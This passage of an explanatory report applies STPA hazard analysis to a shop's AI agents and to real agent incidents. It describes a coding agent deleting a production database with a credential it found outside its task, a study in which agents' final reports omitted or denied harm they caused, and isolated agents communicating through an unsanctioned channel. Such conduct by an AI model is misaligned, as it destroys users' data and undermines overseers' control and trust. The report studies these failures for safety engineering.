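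The sign must also arrive while the orders are waiting. If the first sign is a call from a supplier 45 minutes after it receives an order, the hold delays the call too, until minute 105. By then, 90 orders have gone out and another 120 are waiting. Google's delayed quota cut had the same weakness.

The shop therefore needs separate feedback. When a large order enters the hold, software could ask the warehouse staff to count the kettles on the shelves. On Tuesday they would have found 412, and the shop could have cancelled the order for 450. An order would stay on hold until someone answered, but the delay matters little when delivery takes two weeks. The software would also have to include held orders in the list of goods on order, or the stock agent might order the same goods again.

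Holding the order would not stop the refunds, because the stock agent also reports the shortage to the coordinator. For this, the shop could cap refunds at five per product per day unless a person approves more. Only five of Tuesday's 50 refunds would then go out automatically. Net sales by noon would be 95% of normal, and the operations agent would book

8 × 0.95 = 7.6 servers,

which rounds up to the usual eight. The cap would therefore prevent the slow website too, even though nobody had corrected the stock count. If a batch of kettles really were faulty, though, some customers would wait longer for their money.

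### Turning a loss scenario into a test

These limits are useful only if they work when the data is wrong, so the shop should test them by recreating Monday's failed update. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) traces this kind of testing to Netflix, whose engineers deliberately caused failures in live systems. The shop should use simulated services instead, since its agents spend real money.

Mazumder and Lia (2026), in *AgentCheck*, provide a useful template. Their software records an agent's normal run, repeats it with one tool response changed, and then applies the same fault again after the developer adds a safeguard. On the weakest of five agent configurations, retries raised success after timeouts from 30% to 100%. With stale data, the same agent passed only three or four of ten cases whatever safeguard they tried. Mazumder and Lia did not test cascades, so the shop would have to run all four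 agents together:

| Part of the test | Details |
|---|---|
| Starting state | 412 kettles on the simulated shelves and 62 unfilled orders |
| Fault | The inventory service confirms Monday's delivery but does not save it, so it shows 12 kettles |
| Run | All four agents work through Tuesday, and the simulated warehouse reports 412 kettles when asked |
| Pass condition | The warehouse receives the question within five minutes of the order entering the hold, no supplier order exceeds 50 kettles, no more than five kettle refunds go out, and the website has at least eight servers that evening |
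| Control run | Only 12 kettles are on the shelves, and the order for 450 goes out after the warehouse confirms the count |

The control run is there because a shop that never ordered anything would pass most of the main test. The results should come from the simulated services' records because an agent's own report may be wrong.

One successful run is not enough, because an agent may act differently next time. Even 20 passes in a row don't rule out a failure rate of about 14%, because an agent that fails that often has a 5% chance of passing all 20. The cap and the hold are ordinary software, so the shop can test them separately with far fewer runs.

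When a test fails, it also matters whether the agent had evidence of the problem before it acted. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gave agents false tool results, including updates that reported success but changed nothing. In 44 runs, an agent relied on the false result and evidence against it appeared at some point. The evidence appeared before the agent first used the affected information in only 17 of those runs, so the other 27 can't show that an agent ignored evidence it already had. Similarly, the shop's stock agent has no delivery record, so the test shows whether the limits work but little about the agent's judgement. To test its judgement, the shop could add a delivery note to the conversation before the agent orders.

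### Asking people to confirm

Asking users to confirm actions is a weaker safeguard when it happens too often, because people stop paying attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so this figure alone doesn't show carelessness.

In a test of dangerous commands, human testers caught only 143 of 1,053, or about 14%, according to Hyrax's account of Anthropic's results. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier blocked 937, or 89%, but let 116 through. Anthropic was using the results to support a product change, and other companies' users may behave differently. According to the same account, users rejected 39% of the agent's plans, so they may examine a whole plan more carefully than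 individual commands.

Classifying actions by whether they are reversible does not necessarily reduce the number of approval requests. When Waghmare and Sufi applied their scheme to 1,209 recorded harmless runs, it would have required approval 1,904 times, nine more than a simple rule that separated reading from writing. Doshi and colleagues would require approval only when a decision could lead to a loss.

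The person also needs information that the agent lacks. Someone approving Tuesday's refunds from the inventory screen would see 12 kettles and approve all 50. Asking the warehouse to count the shelves takes more effort than clicking "approve", but it can reveal the mistake.

### When to repeat the analysis

A change to the agents or their surroundings can make an old limit ineffective. The shop should look again at the relevant part of the analysis before making any of these changes, or as soon as it learns of one made by someone else:

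| Change | Example | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New tool | The support agent can look up customers' addresses | The search for paths, and the unsafe actions the tool makes possible |
| New model or instructions | A vendor replaces the stock agent's model | The decision scenarios and the tests |
| New credential | The operations agent can open the order database | The search for paths from that credential |
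| New partner | A supplier puts an agent on its order desk | The system boundary and assumptions about the supplier's messages |
| Large increase in activity | Orders rise to two a minute | The timing estimates, holds and caps |

A new tool can be dangerous in combination with the tools an agent already has. Model Context Protocol describes how an agent can leak data if it has access to private information, reads untrusted content and can communicate with outsiders. The support agent already reads strangers' messages and writes to customers, so adding the address tool would meet the remaining condition by giving it access to private information.

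Hong and colleagues list upgrading a model without enough analysis as an unsafe control action. A new model that performs better on average may still handle the shop's tools differently. Adding more of the same components can also cause problems. In one of Negri's scenarios, a system designed for 20 robots runs 50, and its response time rises from 22 to 180 milliseconds although nothing has failed.

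### Narrow agents and general ones

Doshi and colleagues argue that narrow agents are easier to secure, because precise safety requirements are hard to write for an agent that might do anything. The results from He and colleagues fit this view. With their rules in place, Claude Opus 4.6 completed about 90% of the airline and retail tasks but only 18.6% of the general tasks with files, documents and a command line. Without the rules, it completed 30.2% of the general tasks, although it broke rules in more than half of those. The general tasks were also harder, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of narrowness.

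Tether shows that software can enforce some limits on general agents too, especially limits on where data goes. It is harder to decide in advance whether an unfamiliar command serves the user's purpose.

All four of the shop's agents have narrow jobs, but together they produced Tuesday's cascade. Narrow jobs make it easier to write rules for each agent, but the shop still has to analyse how the agents affect one another. It could start by replacing the operations agent's broad cloud credential with two tools, one to add servers and one to remove them. The agent could then no longer read the payments key, and the shop would have far fewer actions to analyse, but a person would have to handle any repair those two tools could not perform.

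## What STPA has found in software, automation and machine-learning systems

The shop can write rules and tests only for the unsafe actions on its list. If the analyst never noticed that the operations agent could issue refunds, none of the shop's limits would cover them. The value of STPA therefore depends on how many of a system's flaws it finds before the system goes into use.

STPA's miss rate is the share of flaws it fails to find. To measure it, researchers need a system with known flaws and analysts who do not know about them. To compare STPA fairly with another method, they also need similar analysts who spend a similar amount of time using that method. They must count false alarms too, because a team could find every flaw by objecting to every part of the design. Each of the following studies meets some of these conditions, but none meets them all.

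### Design flaws in Google's software

Google reports that its engineers have used STPA on some of the company's most complex systems and found "hundreds of scenarios" with a wide range of impacts. Each analysis took engineer-weeks. The engineers dealt with the problems through quick patches and longer-term redesign before any of the problems caused an outage.

These results are hard to interpret because a list of scenarios can include very unlikely events or ones that an existing safeguard would stop. Carlucci and colleagues, for example, produced roughly 250 scenarios for one coding agent from public documents alone. Google does not say how many systems its engineers analysed or how many of the scenarios needed a fix. It also does not report what share of later outages in those systems the analyses had missed.

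Fixing a flaw early makes it harder to confirm that the flaw would have caused harm. If an engineer adds a missing alert and no outage follows, the alert may have prevented one, or there may not have been one anyway. A team can get better evidence by reproducing the problem in a test version before fixing it.

In Google's podcast episode *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein*, Klein gives more detailed figures for the analysis of road closures on Google Maps. The system was still only a design, and everyone who had looked at it had approved it. Klein asked the developers to spend an hour and a half on STPA, and they found three flaws. They wanted to continue, and five engineers eventually found seven flaws in about 27 working hours, or just under four hours per flaw. That time includes the fixes, which took little work because the engineers only had to rewrite the design document.

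A count of design flaws is more informative than a count of scenarios, because the developers agreed that each flaw needed fixing. Anyone can also follow the logic of the design to confirm at least one of the seven flaws, which is that the software never resends a lost closure.

But STPA was compared only with ordinary design review. Klein (2025) writes in *Mapping a Better Future with STPA* that it caught flaws "that traditional methods missed". At Google, those methods include design and code reviews, and spare capacity. FMEA might have done better. The lost closure begins with a failed request to the map, and an FMEA would normally have a row for that failure. A careful analyst who traced its effects could well have found the same flaw.

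The seven flaws came from about 20% of the control structure. If the rest had as many flaws for its size, the whole design would have contained

7 / 0.2 = 35 flaws,

and the engineers would have found only a fifth of them. The true total was probably lower, since people tend to start with the parts that worry them most. Klein says that Google rarely completes an STPA because the first 20% reveals so much. This may be a sensible use of engineers' time, but results from partial analyses can't show how much a full one would miss.

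Snover, also an engineer at Google, says in the same episode that the most common problem is broken feedback and that the second is that nobody can say what the system's goal is. The shop could check its seven controllers for both problems in an afternoon.

### Blind trials in the nuclear industry

Some of the best evidence comes from nuclear power plants, where researchers have tested hazard analysis on digital controls that had gone wrong. Matt Gibson of the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a power industry research organisation, described one such study to the US nuclear regulator's advisers in June 2023. According to the transcript, NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards* (2023), EPRI chose events whose causes investigators had already established. It then asked people who knew nothing about the events to look for the same problems, using several hazard analysis methods.

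All the methods had strengths and weaknesses, so EPRI advised companies to choose one that suited their purpose. Leveson and Thomas are more favourable to STPA, claiming that it found everything the older methods did in every comparison they knew of. EPRI's *Digital Systems Engineering Framework*, which draws on the same research as EPRI's advice, describes STPA as effective at identifying unsafe control actions in digital systems, and fault trees as effective at identifying random hardware failures.

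EPRI later combined the two in a method called HAZCADS and continued the blind trials. Each team received the technical information that the original designers would have had, but not the outcome. Gibson put the success rate close to 100%.

His summary does not give the number of events, which makes a large difference to what the figure means. Suppose the teams had found the problem in ten events out of ten. A method that misses 26% of such problems would still have about a 5% chance of a perfect score:

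0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05.

HAZCADS also includes fault trees, so its success can't be credited to STPA alone. And the trials cover only flaws that eventually caused an event. Flaws that have never caused one may be harder to find, but this kind of trial can't include them.

Explaining the improvement, Gibson told the NRC committee that HAZCADS was not perfect, and that earlier practice had relied on what individuals happened to know. He had asked another organisation how its best people could spend three weeks in a room and still miss problems, and learned that they had only been brainstorming. If most of the gain comes from using a structured method, a careful FMEA or HAZOP might provide much of it too.

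Thomas (2021), in *Investigation of the Use of System-Theoretic Process Analysis at the NRC*, reports on whether newcomers could use STPA to find real flaws. Fifty-nine of the regulator's staff took part in seminars and workshops. In one exercise, they worked alone on a real control system. In the workshops, random groups of two to eight analysed two real systems from the nuclear industry. Professional teams using standard techniques had overlooked flaws in these systems that led to actual events. The staff learned about the flaws and events only after handing in their results.

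Every group found real flaws, and groups of about four or more produced the most consistent results. The participants had only a short introduction to STPA, which is encouraging for a company without safety specialists. Some of the top performers were specialists in probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates how likely accidents are, although the handbook warns that people who have long used older methods may struggle to learn STPA.

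However, the exercises had no comparison group. The original engineers had to design a working system, while the staff only had to look for problems in it. A fresh group using FMEA, or no particular method, might also have found some of the flaws. Thomas does not report how many known flaws each group missed or how many of its other concerns were unfounded. The groups could also question an expert facilitator about the process, and a small company might not have one. Thomas led the investigation and is a co-author of the handbook.

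The staff's own section of the report is more cautious. They considered a plant whose owner wants to omit a backup of a different design because an STPA has supposedly identified every significant hazard. They said they had no criteria for judging the analysts' competence and did not understand well what affects the quality of such an analysis. They also thought that current ways of checking a system would be inadequate without that backup.

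The shop could face a similar choice. Suppose its STPA finds no remaining way for the stock agent to place a bad order, and the owner proposes removing the 60-minute hold. That finding is a poor reason to remove the hold, which also protects against causes the analysis missed.

### A controlled experiment with students

The nuclear trials used real flaws, but these accounts of them do not include a score for each method. *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) reports such scores from an experiment at the University of Stuttgart.

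Twenty-one students worked in three groups of seven. Each group used STPA, FMEA and fault tree analysis once, on a different system each time. The systems were a train's doors, a car's anti-lock brakes, and equipment that warns pilots of nearby aircraft. The groups had two hours of training in each method and then two hours to list safety requirements for the software.

| Average result | STPA | FMEA | Fault tree |
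|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the requirements listed | 44.3% | 32.6% | 23.1% |
| Share of the kinds of requirement listed | 70% | 63% | 40% |
| Minutes taken | 116 | 94 | 88 |

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner calculated the first row, which they call "recall", by dividing the number of requirements from each method by the total from all three. Recall usually means the share of real items that a search finds, but they had no independent list of what the students should have found.

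The three figures add up to 100%, which suggests that the researchers did not merge duplicates. If three groups had each listed the same ten requirements, each would score 100% (10/10) with duplicates merged, but 33% (10/30) without merging, and only the unmerged scores would add up to 100%. The three figures would also add up to 100% if no two groups listed the same requirement, but this is unlikely for groups studying the same train doors.

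STPA's 44.3% is therefore best understood as its share of all the requirements the students wrote. The STPA groups wrote roughly a third more than the FMEA groups and nearly twice as many as the fault tree groups, but the experiment did not test whether the extra requirements were correct or important. STPA covered only slightly more kinds of requirement than FMEA, so its advantage over FMEA was mainly in quantity.

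The researchers consider STPA the least efficient method because it took the longest, but by their figures it produced about 10% more per minute than FMEA and 45% more than fault trees. The STPA groups used almost all of the two hours, so they may have run out of time.

The difference in quantity was statistically significant, but it comes from only nine lists, one for each combination of method and system, so one unusually good or weak group could have changed the averages a lot. The students also had little experience of safety analysis. Professionals who have used FMEA for years might do better with it than these students did.

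### FMEA and STPA on the same car

*Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) found much less difference between the two methods. The researchers carried out an FMEA of a system that warns a driver of a likely collision and brakes if the driver does not respond. They compared it with an STPA of the same system that Sulaman and others had published in 2014. STPA identified 22 hazards and FMEA 21, so the researchers concluded that the two methods deliver similar results. Their "hazards" are closer to unsafe control actions, such as a missing brake signal.

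Although the totals were similar, the lists were not. Eleven hazards appeared on both lists, 11 only on the STPA list and eight only on the FMEA list, which makes 30 different hazards. (A diagram in the paper shows nine found only by STPA. It seems to count the shared hazards from the FMEA side, where two of them appear as two hazards each.)

The paper also gives the percentage of hazards of each kind, from which it is possible to work out the numbers. Some hazards count as more than one kind:

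| Kind of hazard | Found by either method | Found by STPA | Found by FMEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction between components | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Software error | 21 | 16 | 13 |
| Component failure | 21 | 15 | 15 |

STPA found all five interaction hazards, as its developers would expect, although five is a small number. It missed six component-failure hazards that FMEA found, even though an STPA can include everything an FMEA finds. Neither method found a hazard involving human error, which the researchers attribute to the system's limited human input. The shop depends heavily on the person on call, so this comparison can't show how well either method would analyze that person's role.

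The STPA list gave more detailed causes. For example, it often distinguished a signal that never arrives from one that arrives late. This is useful because resending a brake signal may help if it was lost, but will not make a late signal arrive in time.

Matching the lists required judgement, and another analyst might have matched more of the hazards. For example, three of the hazards that the paper assigns only to STPA involve unnecessary automatic braking, but the paper also uses false activation of the brakes as an example of an FMEA failure mode.

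The overlap makes it possible to estimate what both methods missed. Biologists use the same idea to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back, and see what share of a second catch has marks. Here, FMEA found 11 of STPA's 22 hazards, or half. If it found half of all the hazards in the system, the total would be twice the number it found. Counting at STPA's level of detail, FMEA found 11 + 8 = 19, so the total would be

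19 / 0.5 = 38.

STPA would have missed 38 − 22 = 16 of these, including eight that FMEA missed too.

This estimate is rough because it assumes that finding a hazard with one method does not affect the chance of finding it with the other. The true total is higher than 38 if some hazards are hard to find by any method, and lower if each method is especially good at finding what the other misses. Nobody checked the hazards against a record of real failures.

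Even without the estimate, the comparison supports the earlier suggestion to add a short FMEA to the shop's STPA. In the car study, adding the second method increased the number of hazards found from 22 to 30.

### Machine learning and language models

Research on machine learning has so far mostly shown how an analyst could apply STPA, without measuring how well it works. *Using System Theoretic Process Analysis to Advance Safety in LLM-enabled Software Systems* (Schulker, 2024) is an early proposal from Carnegie Mellon University. Schulker considered using a language model to answer questions about military planning orders, which can run to more than 100 pages. Plenty of general advice, tests and tools for AI safety already existed, but a team still had to decide which of them mattered for this use. Schulker proposed starting with the losses to prevent and using STPA to work towards limits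 on each part of the system.

This proposal, from January 2024, is now mainly of historical interest. Its system answers questions, so a wrong answer is bad feedback to a human planner, who still decides what to do. The shop's agents act on their own decisions, so an analyst has to examine many more control actions.

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) gives analysts AI-related prompts for each part of a control loop and demonstrates the approach on a fictional intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats.

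The paper uses "loss of control" more broadly than many discussions of AI. It quotes the *International AI Safety Report*, which reserves the term for AI systems that operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. Under STAMP, any violation of a system's safety constraints is a loss of control. Tuesday's kettle order therefore qualifies, even though the person on call could have stopped every agent. A long list of loss-of-control scenarios may thus consist mostly of ordinary mistakes.

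Barrett and colleagues limit their work to a simple control loop in a system that is already operating. They list several cases they have not yet fully addressed, including systems with multiple agents and systems with no single controller, which are the cases that matter most for cascades. They also leave open whether the approach would work for AI whose general abilities match or exceed those of people, since there can be no evidence about that yet.

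To test whether the prompts help, researchers could ask similar teams to analyse the same system with and without them. A prompt about agents that pursue hidden goals will almost certainly produce some scenarios about hidden goals, so researchers would have to check whether the teams also find more real flaws, and whether the extra scenarios take time away from more ordinary problems such as an out-of-date stock count.

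The work by Carlucci, Hong, Doshi and their colleagues has similar limits because it relied on public documents, a worked example and a logical model. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* found a concrete gap, the unlogged call to a language model, but we can't tell from one finding how many other flaws it missed.

### More findings and better findings

A longer list of possible problems can include fewer of the serious ones and take more time to check. Suppose the design of the shop contains 12 serious flaws. One team uses STPA and lists 100 possible problems, including eight of the 12. Another uses FMEA and lists 60, including nine. At 15 minutes per entry, the STPA list takes 25 hours to check and the FMEA list takes 15.

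The studies differ in what they counted and in whether they could tell a real flaw from a mere possibility:

| Source | What it counted | Known flaws to check against | Connection with STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Scenarios | None | Uses and promotes the method |
| NRC transcript | Real events whose causes the teams found | Yes | EPRI builds its own method on STPA |
| Thomas | Groups that found real flaws | Yes | Thomas co-wrote the handbook |
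| Abdulkhaleq and Wagner | Requirements listed | None | Both have published with Leveson |
| Sulaman and colleagues | Hazards listed | None | Sulaman had already used STPA on the same system |

None of these studies both tested systems with known flaws and scored each method separately, so even combined, their results do not give a miss rate for STPA. They do support the weaker conclusion that STPA can find real flaws that earlier reviews missed, and that FMEA can find hazards that an STPA analysis misses.

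The evidence is more consistent about the kind of flaw STPA finds. Google's engineers mostly found broken feedback, and the car study's STPA found every interaction hazard on either list. EPRI also considers the method effective for unsafe control actions. Tuesday's cascade came from these kinds of flaws, so a team worried about similar failures has more reason to choose STPA than a team worried about failing disks.

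Much of the favourable evidence for STPA comes from people who developed or adopted it. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner describe a 2014 comparison in which Leveson and others applied STPA to an aircraft's wheel brakes. STPA identified hazards that the standard aviation process had omitted, particularly those involving software, people and operations. Leveson developed STPA, so this may show the best the method can do. But developers choose which examples to study and publish, and they have more reason to report a success than a failure.

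Sulaman and colleagues have less of a stake in STPA, and they found the smallest advantage for it. Its developers' enthusiasm may have inflated the other results, or Sulaman and colleagues may have studied a simpler system or applied STPA less skilfully. There are too few comparisons to separate these explanations.

An analysis would take little enough time that the shop could do one despite the remaining doubt. Google's five engineers spent a little over five hours each on the road-closure design. If the shop had spent a similar amount of time and found only that a list of goods on order was missing, it would have prevented Wednesday's unnecessary order for 400 kettles. The evidence is much weaker support for giving the agents more authority, because that decision depends on the flaws that the analysis did not find.

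### Measuring detection in a system of agents

None of these studies measures how many unsafe actions STPA finds in a deployed system of agents that work across several services. The results from Google and the nuclear industry may partly apply to such agents, since they also depend on feedback and can receive a wrong figure from a working program. But engineers can usually list everything a reactor's controls can do, and they would find that much harder for an agent with a shell or a broad credential.

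Researchers could compare the methods directly by planting known flaws in a design like the shop's, such as a payments key on a web server or a missing list of open orders, and giving it to teams that don't know about them. Some teams would use STPA, some would use FMEA, and some would review the design without a set method, all for the same number of hours. Each method would need several teams, because one team may be better than another. The people scoring the teams' lists of flaws should not know which method produced each list.

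The test would also need many flaws. If STPA found 14 out of 20, its measured detection rate would be 70%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 46% to 88%. With 70 out of 100, the range would narrow to about 60% to 79%. Both ranges assume that finding one flaw doesn't change the chance of finding another, which is doubtful when several flaws involve the same service.

Teams would probably report problems that nobody had planted, and some of these would be real. Such reports are easier to check for agents than for power plants, because researchers can build simulated services and try out each problem with little effort. If a team warns that a slow confirmation could make the stock agent order twice, the researchers can delay the confirmation and count the orders.

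## Testing the method against agent incidents

Nobody has measured STPA's miss rate on agents, but an analyst can do a rougher check by taking a real incident and asking what an analysis written beforehand would have needed to contain to catch it. Two incidents have public accounts detailed enough for this. In both, a coding agent reportedly deleted something that customers were using, and people disagree about who was at fault.

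### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On 24 April 2026, its coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in staging, a separate copy of the system for trying out changes. Jer Crane, the company's founder, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent ran into a credential mismatch and decided on its own to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the hosting company.

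To do this, the agent looked for an access token and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but the token also allowed deletions. The agent sent one request, and Railway's software deleted the volume that held the production database, along with the backups stored on it. Crane says this took nine seconds.

On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars, and the rental companies had no record of who they were. PocketOS restored a backup from three months earlier, and Crane spent the day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. After the restore, the database no longer matched the payments service's records. Businesses that had signed up within those three months had no accounts in the database, but the payments service was still billing them.

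Crane's figure of "30+ hours" is how long he had waited for Railway to say whether it could recover the data. By then customers were working again with large gaps in their records, although Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* describes a 30-hour outage. Railway did recover the data, as Crane announced on 27 April in a message quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Abdelwahab writes that Railway keeps separate disaster backups offsite and that PocketOS got all its data back.

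Abdelwahab confirms the request, the stored token, the token's wide authority and the recovery, but only Crane describes the staging task, the nine seconds and the trouble on Saturday. Crane asked the agent for its reasons, and it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and that it had broken a rule against destructive commands. Futurism calls Crane's account "not wholly reliable" because it relies on the agent's explanation.

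An agent's account of its own actions can be unreliable. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 96 reported agent incidents in simulation and compared what agents did with what they reported. The final message omitted or denied the harm in 77 of 136 harmful sessions with Gemini 3.5 Flash and in 18 of 49 with GPT-5.6-luna. The PocketOS agent admitted the harm, but the reasons it gave could still be wrong.

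### The entries that would have mattered

An STPA of PocketOS would have needed at least two hazards:

- P-1: The production database is missing while rental companies depend on it.
- P-2: The company has no recent copy of the database that it can restore itself.

The unsafe control actions belong to three controllers. The last column gives the information that would lead an analyst to each one.

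| Controller | Unsafe control action | Where to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Does not ask for help when a credential fails and it has no safe way to continue [P-1] | Tools granted |
| Agent | Deletes a volume when production is using it [P-1] | Credentials within reach |
| Cloud provider | Issues a token for the whole account when the customer only needs to manage domains [P-1] | Credentials within reach |
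| Cloud provider | Deletes a volume before the customer has had time to notice a mistake [P-1] | Provider's documentation |
| Cloud provider | Deletes a volume's backups when the customer has no other recent copy [P-2] | Provider's documentation |
| Company | Leaves a token where the agent can read it when the token can delete production [P-1] | Credentials within reach |
| Company | Does not keep a copy elsewhere when deleting the volume would also delete its backups [P-2] | Provider's documentation |
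| Company | Stops the agent too late, after it has sent a deletion [P-1] | Tools granted |

Crane does not list the agent's tools, but the agent must have been able to read files and send requests over the internet, probably through a shell. From those tools alone, an analyst could have seen that the agent might continue when it should ask, and that it could act before anyone stopped it. The analyst might also have written an entry about deleting staging data. But the agent deleted production data using a credential that nobody had given it for this task, so an analyst working only from the tools would probably have missed that hazard.

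A search for control paths missing from the diagram would have found the token, but the analyst would also have had to check what it allowed. Crane writes that PocketOS did not know the token could delete volumes and would never have stored it if it had known. An analyst who recorded the token by its purpose, as "the domain token", would have missed this too.

Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether PocketOS could have chosen a safer token. Crane says Railway's tokens can't be limited by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab says customers could already limit a token to a workspace, a project or an environment, but admits that Railway's process for creating tokens did not make this choice obvious. Neither describes a token that could only manage domains. A token limited to staging would have protected production, but a token created to manage production's domains might still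 have been able to delete the production database.

The entries about backups do not depend on the token, or even on an agent, since an engineer could have deleted the same volume by mistake. If PocketOS had copied its database to another company every night, it would have lost at most a day's bookings while it waited for Railway. An analysis that missed the token could therefore still have prevented most of the harm.

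Several commentators argued over which company should have prevented the deletion. Crane wants cloud providers to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself. The Daily WTF is sceptical, because most providers ask for no such confirmation and narrow, well-guarded keys are the usual protection. This argument changes little for an analyst at PocketOS. Railway's software is outside the system boundary, so the analyst has to assume that it will carry out any deletion requested with a valid token, and concentrate on the token and the backups. An analyst at Railway would have the opposite problem, because Railway can't control where customers leave their tokens.

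The analyst would still need loss scenarios to explain why an agent might delete a live database. If the agent's explanation is right, it believed the volume belonged to staging, and the analyst would ask whether anything the agent had read showed otherwise. Wang and colleagues asked a similar question about 164 harmful sessions by two models. In 64 of them, the agent had already read a tool output that showed the danger, so these are decision scenarios. In the other 100, it had read nothing that showed the danger, so the fault was in the feedback. In all 164 sessions, the agent acted without first naming the danger in its own text.

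Crane stresses that PocketOS was using the best model on sale. Wang and colleagues found that the choice among five recent models explained only 2% of the variation in how often agents caused harm, while differences between the rebuilt incidents explained 75%. This supports STPA's emphasis on the system around the agent. But the five models were from roughly the same generation. Older or weaker models repeated 23 of the failures that none of the five repeated, so a better model can help.

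### Two accounts of the Cost Explorer interruption

In mid-December 2025, Cost Explorer, an Amazon Web Services (AWS) service that shows customers what they are spending, was interrupted. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* (2026) summarises the Financial Times account, which came from four people familiar with the matter. According to that account, engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make some changes. The agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the service was down for 13 hours, mainly in China.

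Amazon blames user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and says the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It says the interruption affected one service in one of its 39 regions, and that no customers contacted it about the problem. The company told reporters that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but the employee involved had broader permissions than expected. Amazon denies a second AWS outage that the newspaper attributed to AI tools.

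These accounts are less opposed than they sound. Amazon accepts that AI tools were involved, and its public statement does not address whether Kiro deleted the environment. An analyst could include both explanations as unsafe control actions:

- Kiro deletes an environment when customers are using the service that runs in it.
- The person managing access gives an engineer's role permission to delete an environment when the engineer's work does not require it.

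Both accounts lead to the same hazard, a service that is unavailable when customers need it. If the role was too broad, Amazon should narrow it. If the agent also chose badly, Amazon needs a limit that works even when an agent with a legitimate role makes a poor choice. The peer review that Amazon has since required for production access could help with both. The loss scenarios also depend on whether Kiro asked for authorisation, which neither account covers.

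The disagreement still matters for other purposes, such as deciding whether agents make outages more common. Amazon may be right that a person with the same role could have deleted the environment, but an engineer might have been much less likely to choose such a drastic fix. Wang and colleagues rebuilt the incident and could not get an agent to repeat the deletion. This does not show that Kiro wasn't at fault, because public reports give the harmful command but little of what led up to it, and the researchers had to guess the rest.

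The incident is weak evidence for STPA because the method can accommodate either explanation. An analysis that listed both would look successful whichever one was true.

The drawing can also be wrong. For example, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated through an unsanctioned channel.

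### The problem of hindsight

Anyone who writes a table of unsafe control actions after reading Crane's post will include the token. On 23 April, the token would have been one of many entries, perhaps a hundred, about files, passwords and services. An analyst might have listed it near the bottom and never reached it.

A partial remedy is to allow only information that was available before the incident. In *Postgress volume lost*, posted on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, a Railway customer (antjanlaban, 2026) asked for help after deleting the wrong production volume with the same kind of request. A Railway employee replied that the dashboard's 48-hour recovery window did not cover such requests, and quoted a warning from Railway's documentation that these requests delete data permanently. The forum does not give the reply's exact date, but the original post already showed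 that one mistaken request could destroy a production database.

The danger to the backups was also public. Railway's documentation page *Backups* contains the sentence "Wiping a volume deletes all backups", which Crane quoted the day after the incident. An analyst could therefore have found two of the provider's unsafe control actions without hindsight. It is less clear that an analyst could have found the danger of the token, since PocketOS itself did not know how much the token could do.

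This check reduces hindsight bias but doesn't remove it. A warning in a provider's documentation is easy to find when you already know it matters, but the shop's analyst would have to read about all five services the shop uses without knowing which warning would turn out to be important.

Choosing cases by their outcomes creates another bias. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes three developers who ran coding agents without approving each command, on computers with credentials for production databases. Two of the agents deleted tables in production. The tables were temporary and the developers meant to rebuild them, so the company lost no data and did not record a security incident. The conditions closely resembled those at PocketOS, but a study of reported incidents would never include this company. If the company's hazard analysis had listed this danger, a scorer who looked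 only at losses would have counted it as a false alarm.

A blind test on past incidents would be better. Researchers could give analysts the PocketOS design as it stood on 23 April without telling them the outcome, as in the nuclear industry's trials. A description that mentioned a token in an unrelated file would reveal the answer, but analysts couldn't find the token if the description left it out. The researchers would therefore have to supply all the files, or a large sample chosen without regard to the incident. They would also need analysts who had not read about it.

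### Scoring hazard analyses against incident records

Hospitals using FMEA have come closer to the test that agents need. *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment* (Gilmore and Rowbottom, 2021) examines radiotherapy for lung cancer at an English hospital. A team of seven identified 36 failure modes in about 30 hours of staff time. The researchers compared the list with 38 incidents that staff had reported over two years. The team had not predicted 13 of the incidents (34%).

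They cite another radiotherapy study in which an FMEA missed 13 of 33 incidents. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* reports a similar result for two antibiotics, where the teams had not identified the types of nine of the 22 incidents. In these three comparisons, the analyses missed between 34% and 41% of incidents.

Gilmore and Rowbottom's team missed 13 incidents, of which six were delays, three were problems with appointment times and two were scans that staff failed to take. Seven of the nine missed antibiotic incidents were omitted doses. Gilmore and Rowbottom explain that their team had mostly discussed wrong actions and paid less attention to delays and omitted actions. STPA requires analysts to consider missing and late actions for every controller, so it might have caught more of these incidents, but none of the studies tested that.

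Another weakness of the comparisons is that the incidents came from existing records, so members of Gilmore and Rowbottom's team may have remembered some of them while writing the list. The reports were also voluntary, and none of the 38 came from a doctor.

### A test with an analysis dated before deployment

A fairer test for agents would fix the analysis before the incidents happen:

1. Researchers recruit companies that are about to deploy agents across several services, without selecting those that seem especially safe or dangerous.
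2. Before each launch, separate teams analyse the design with different methods, as in the test with planted flaws.
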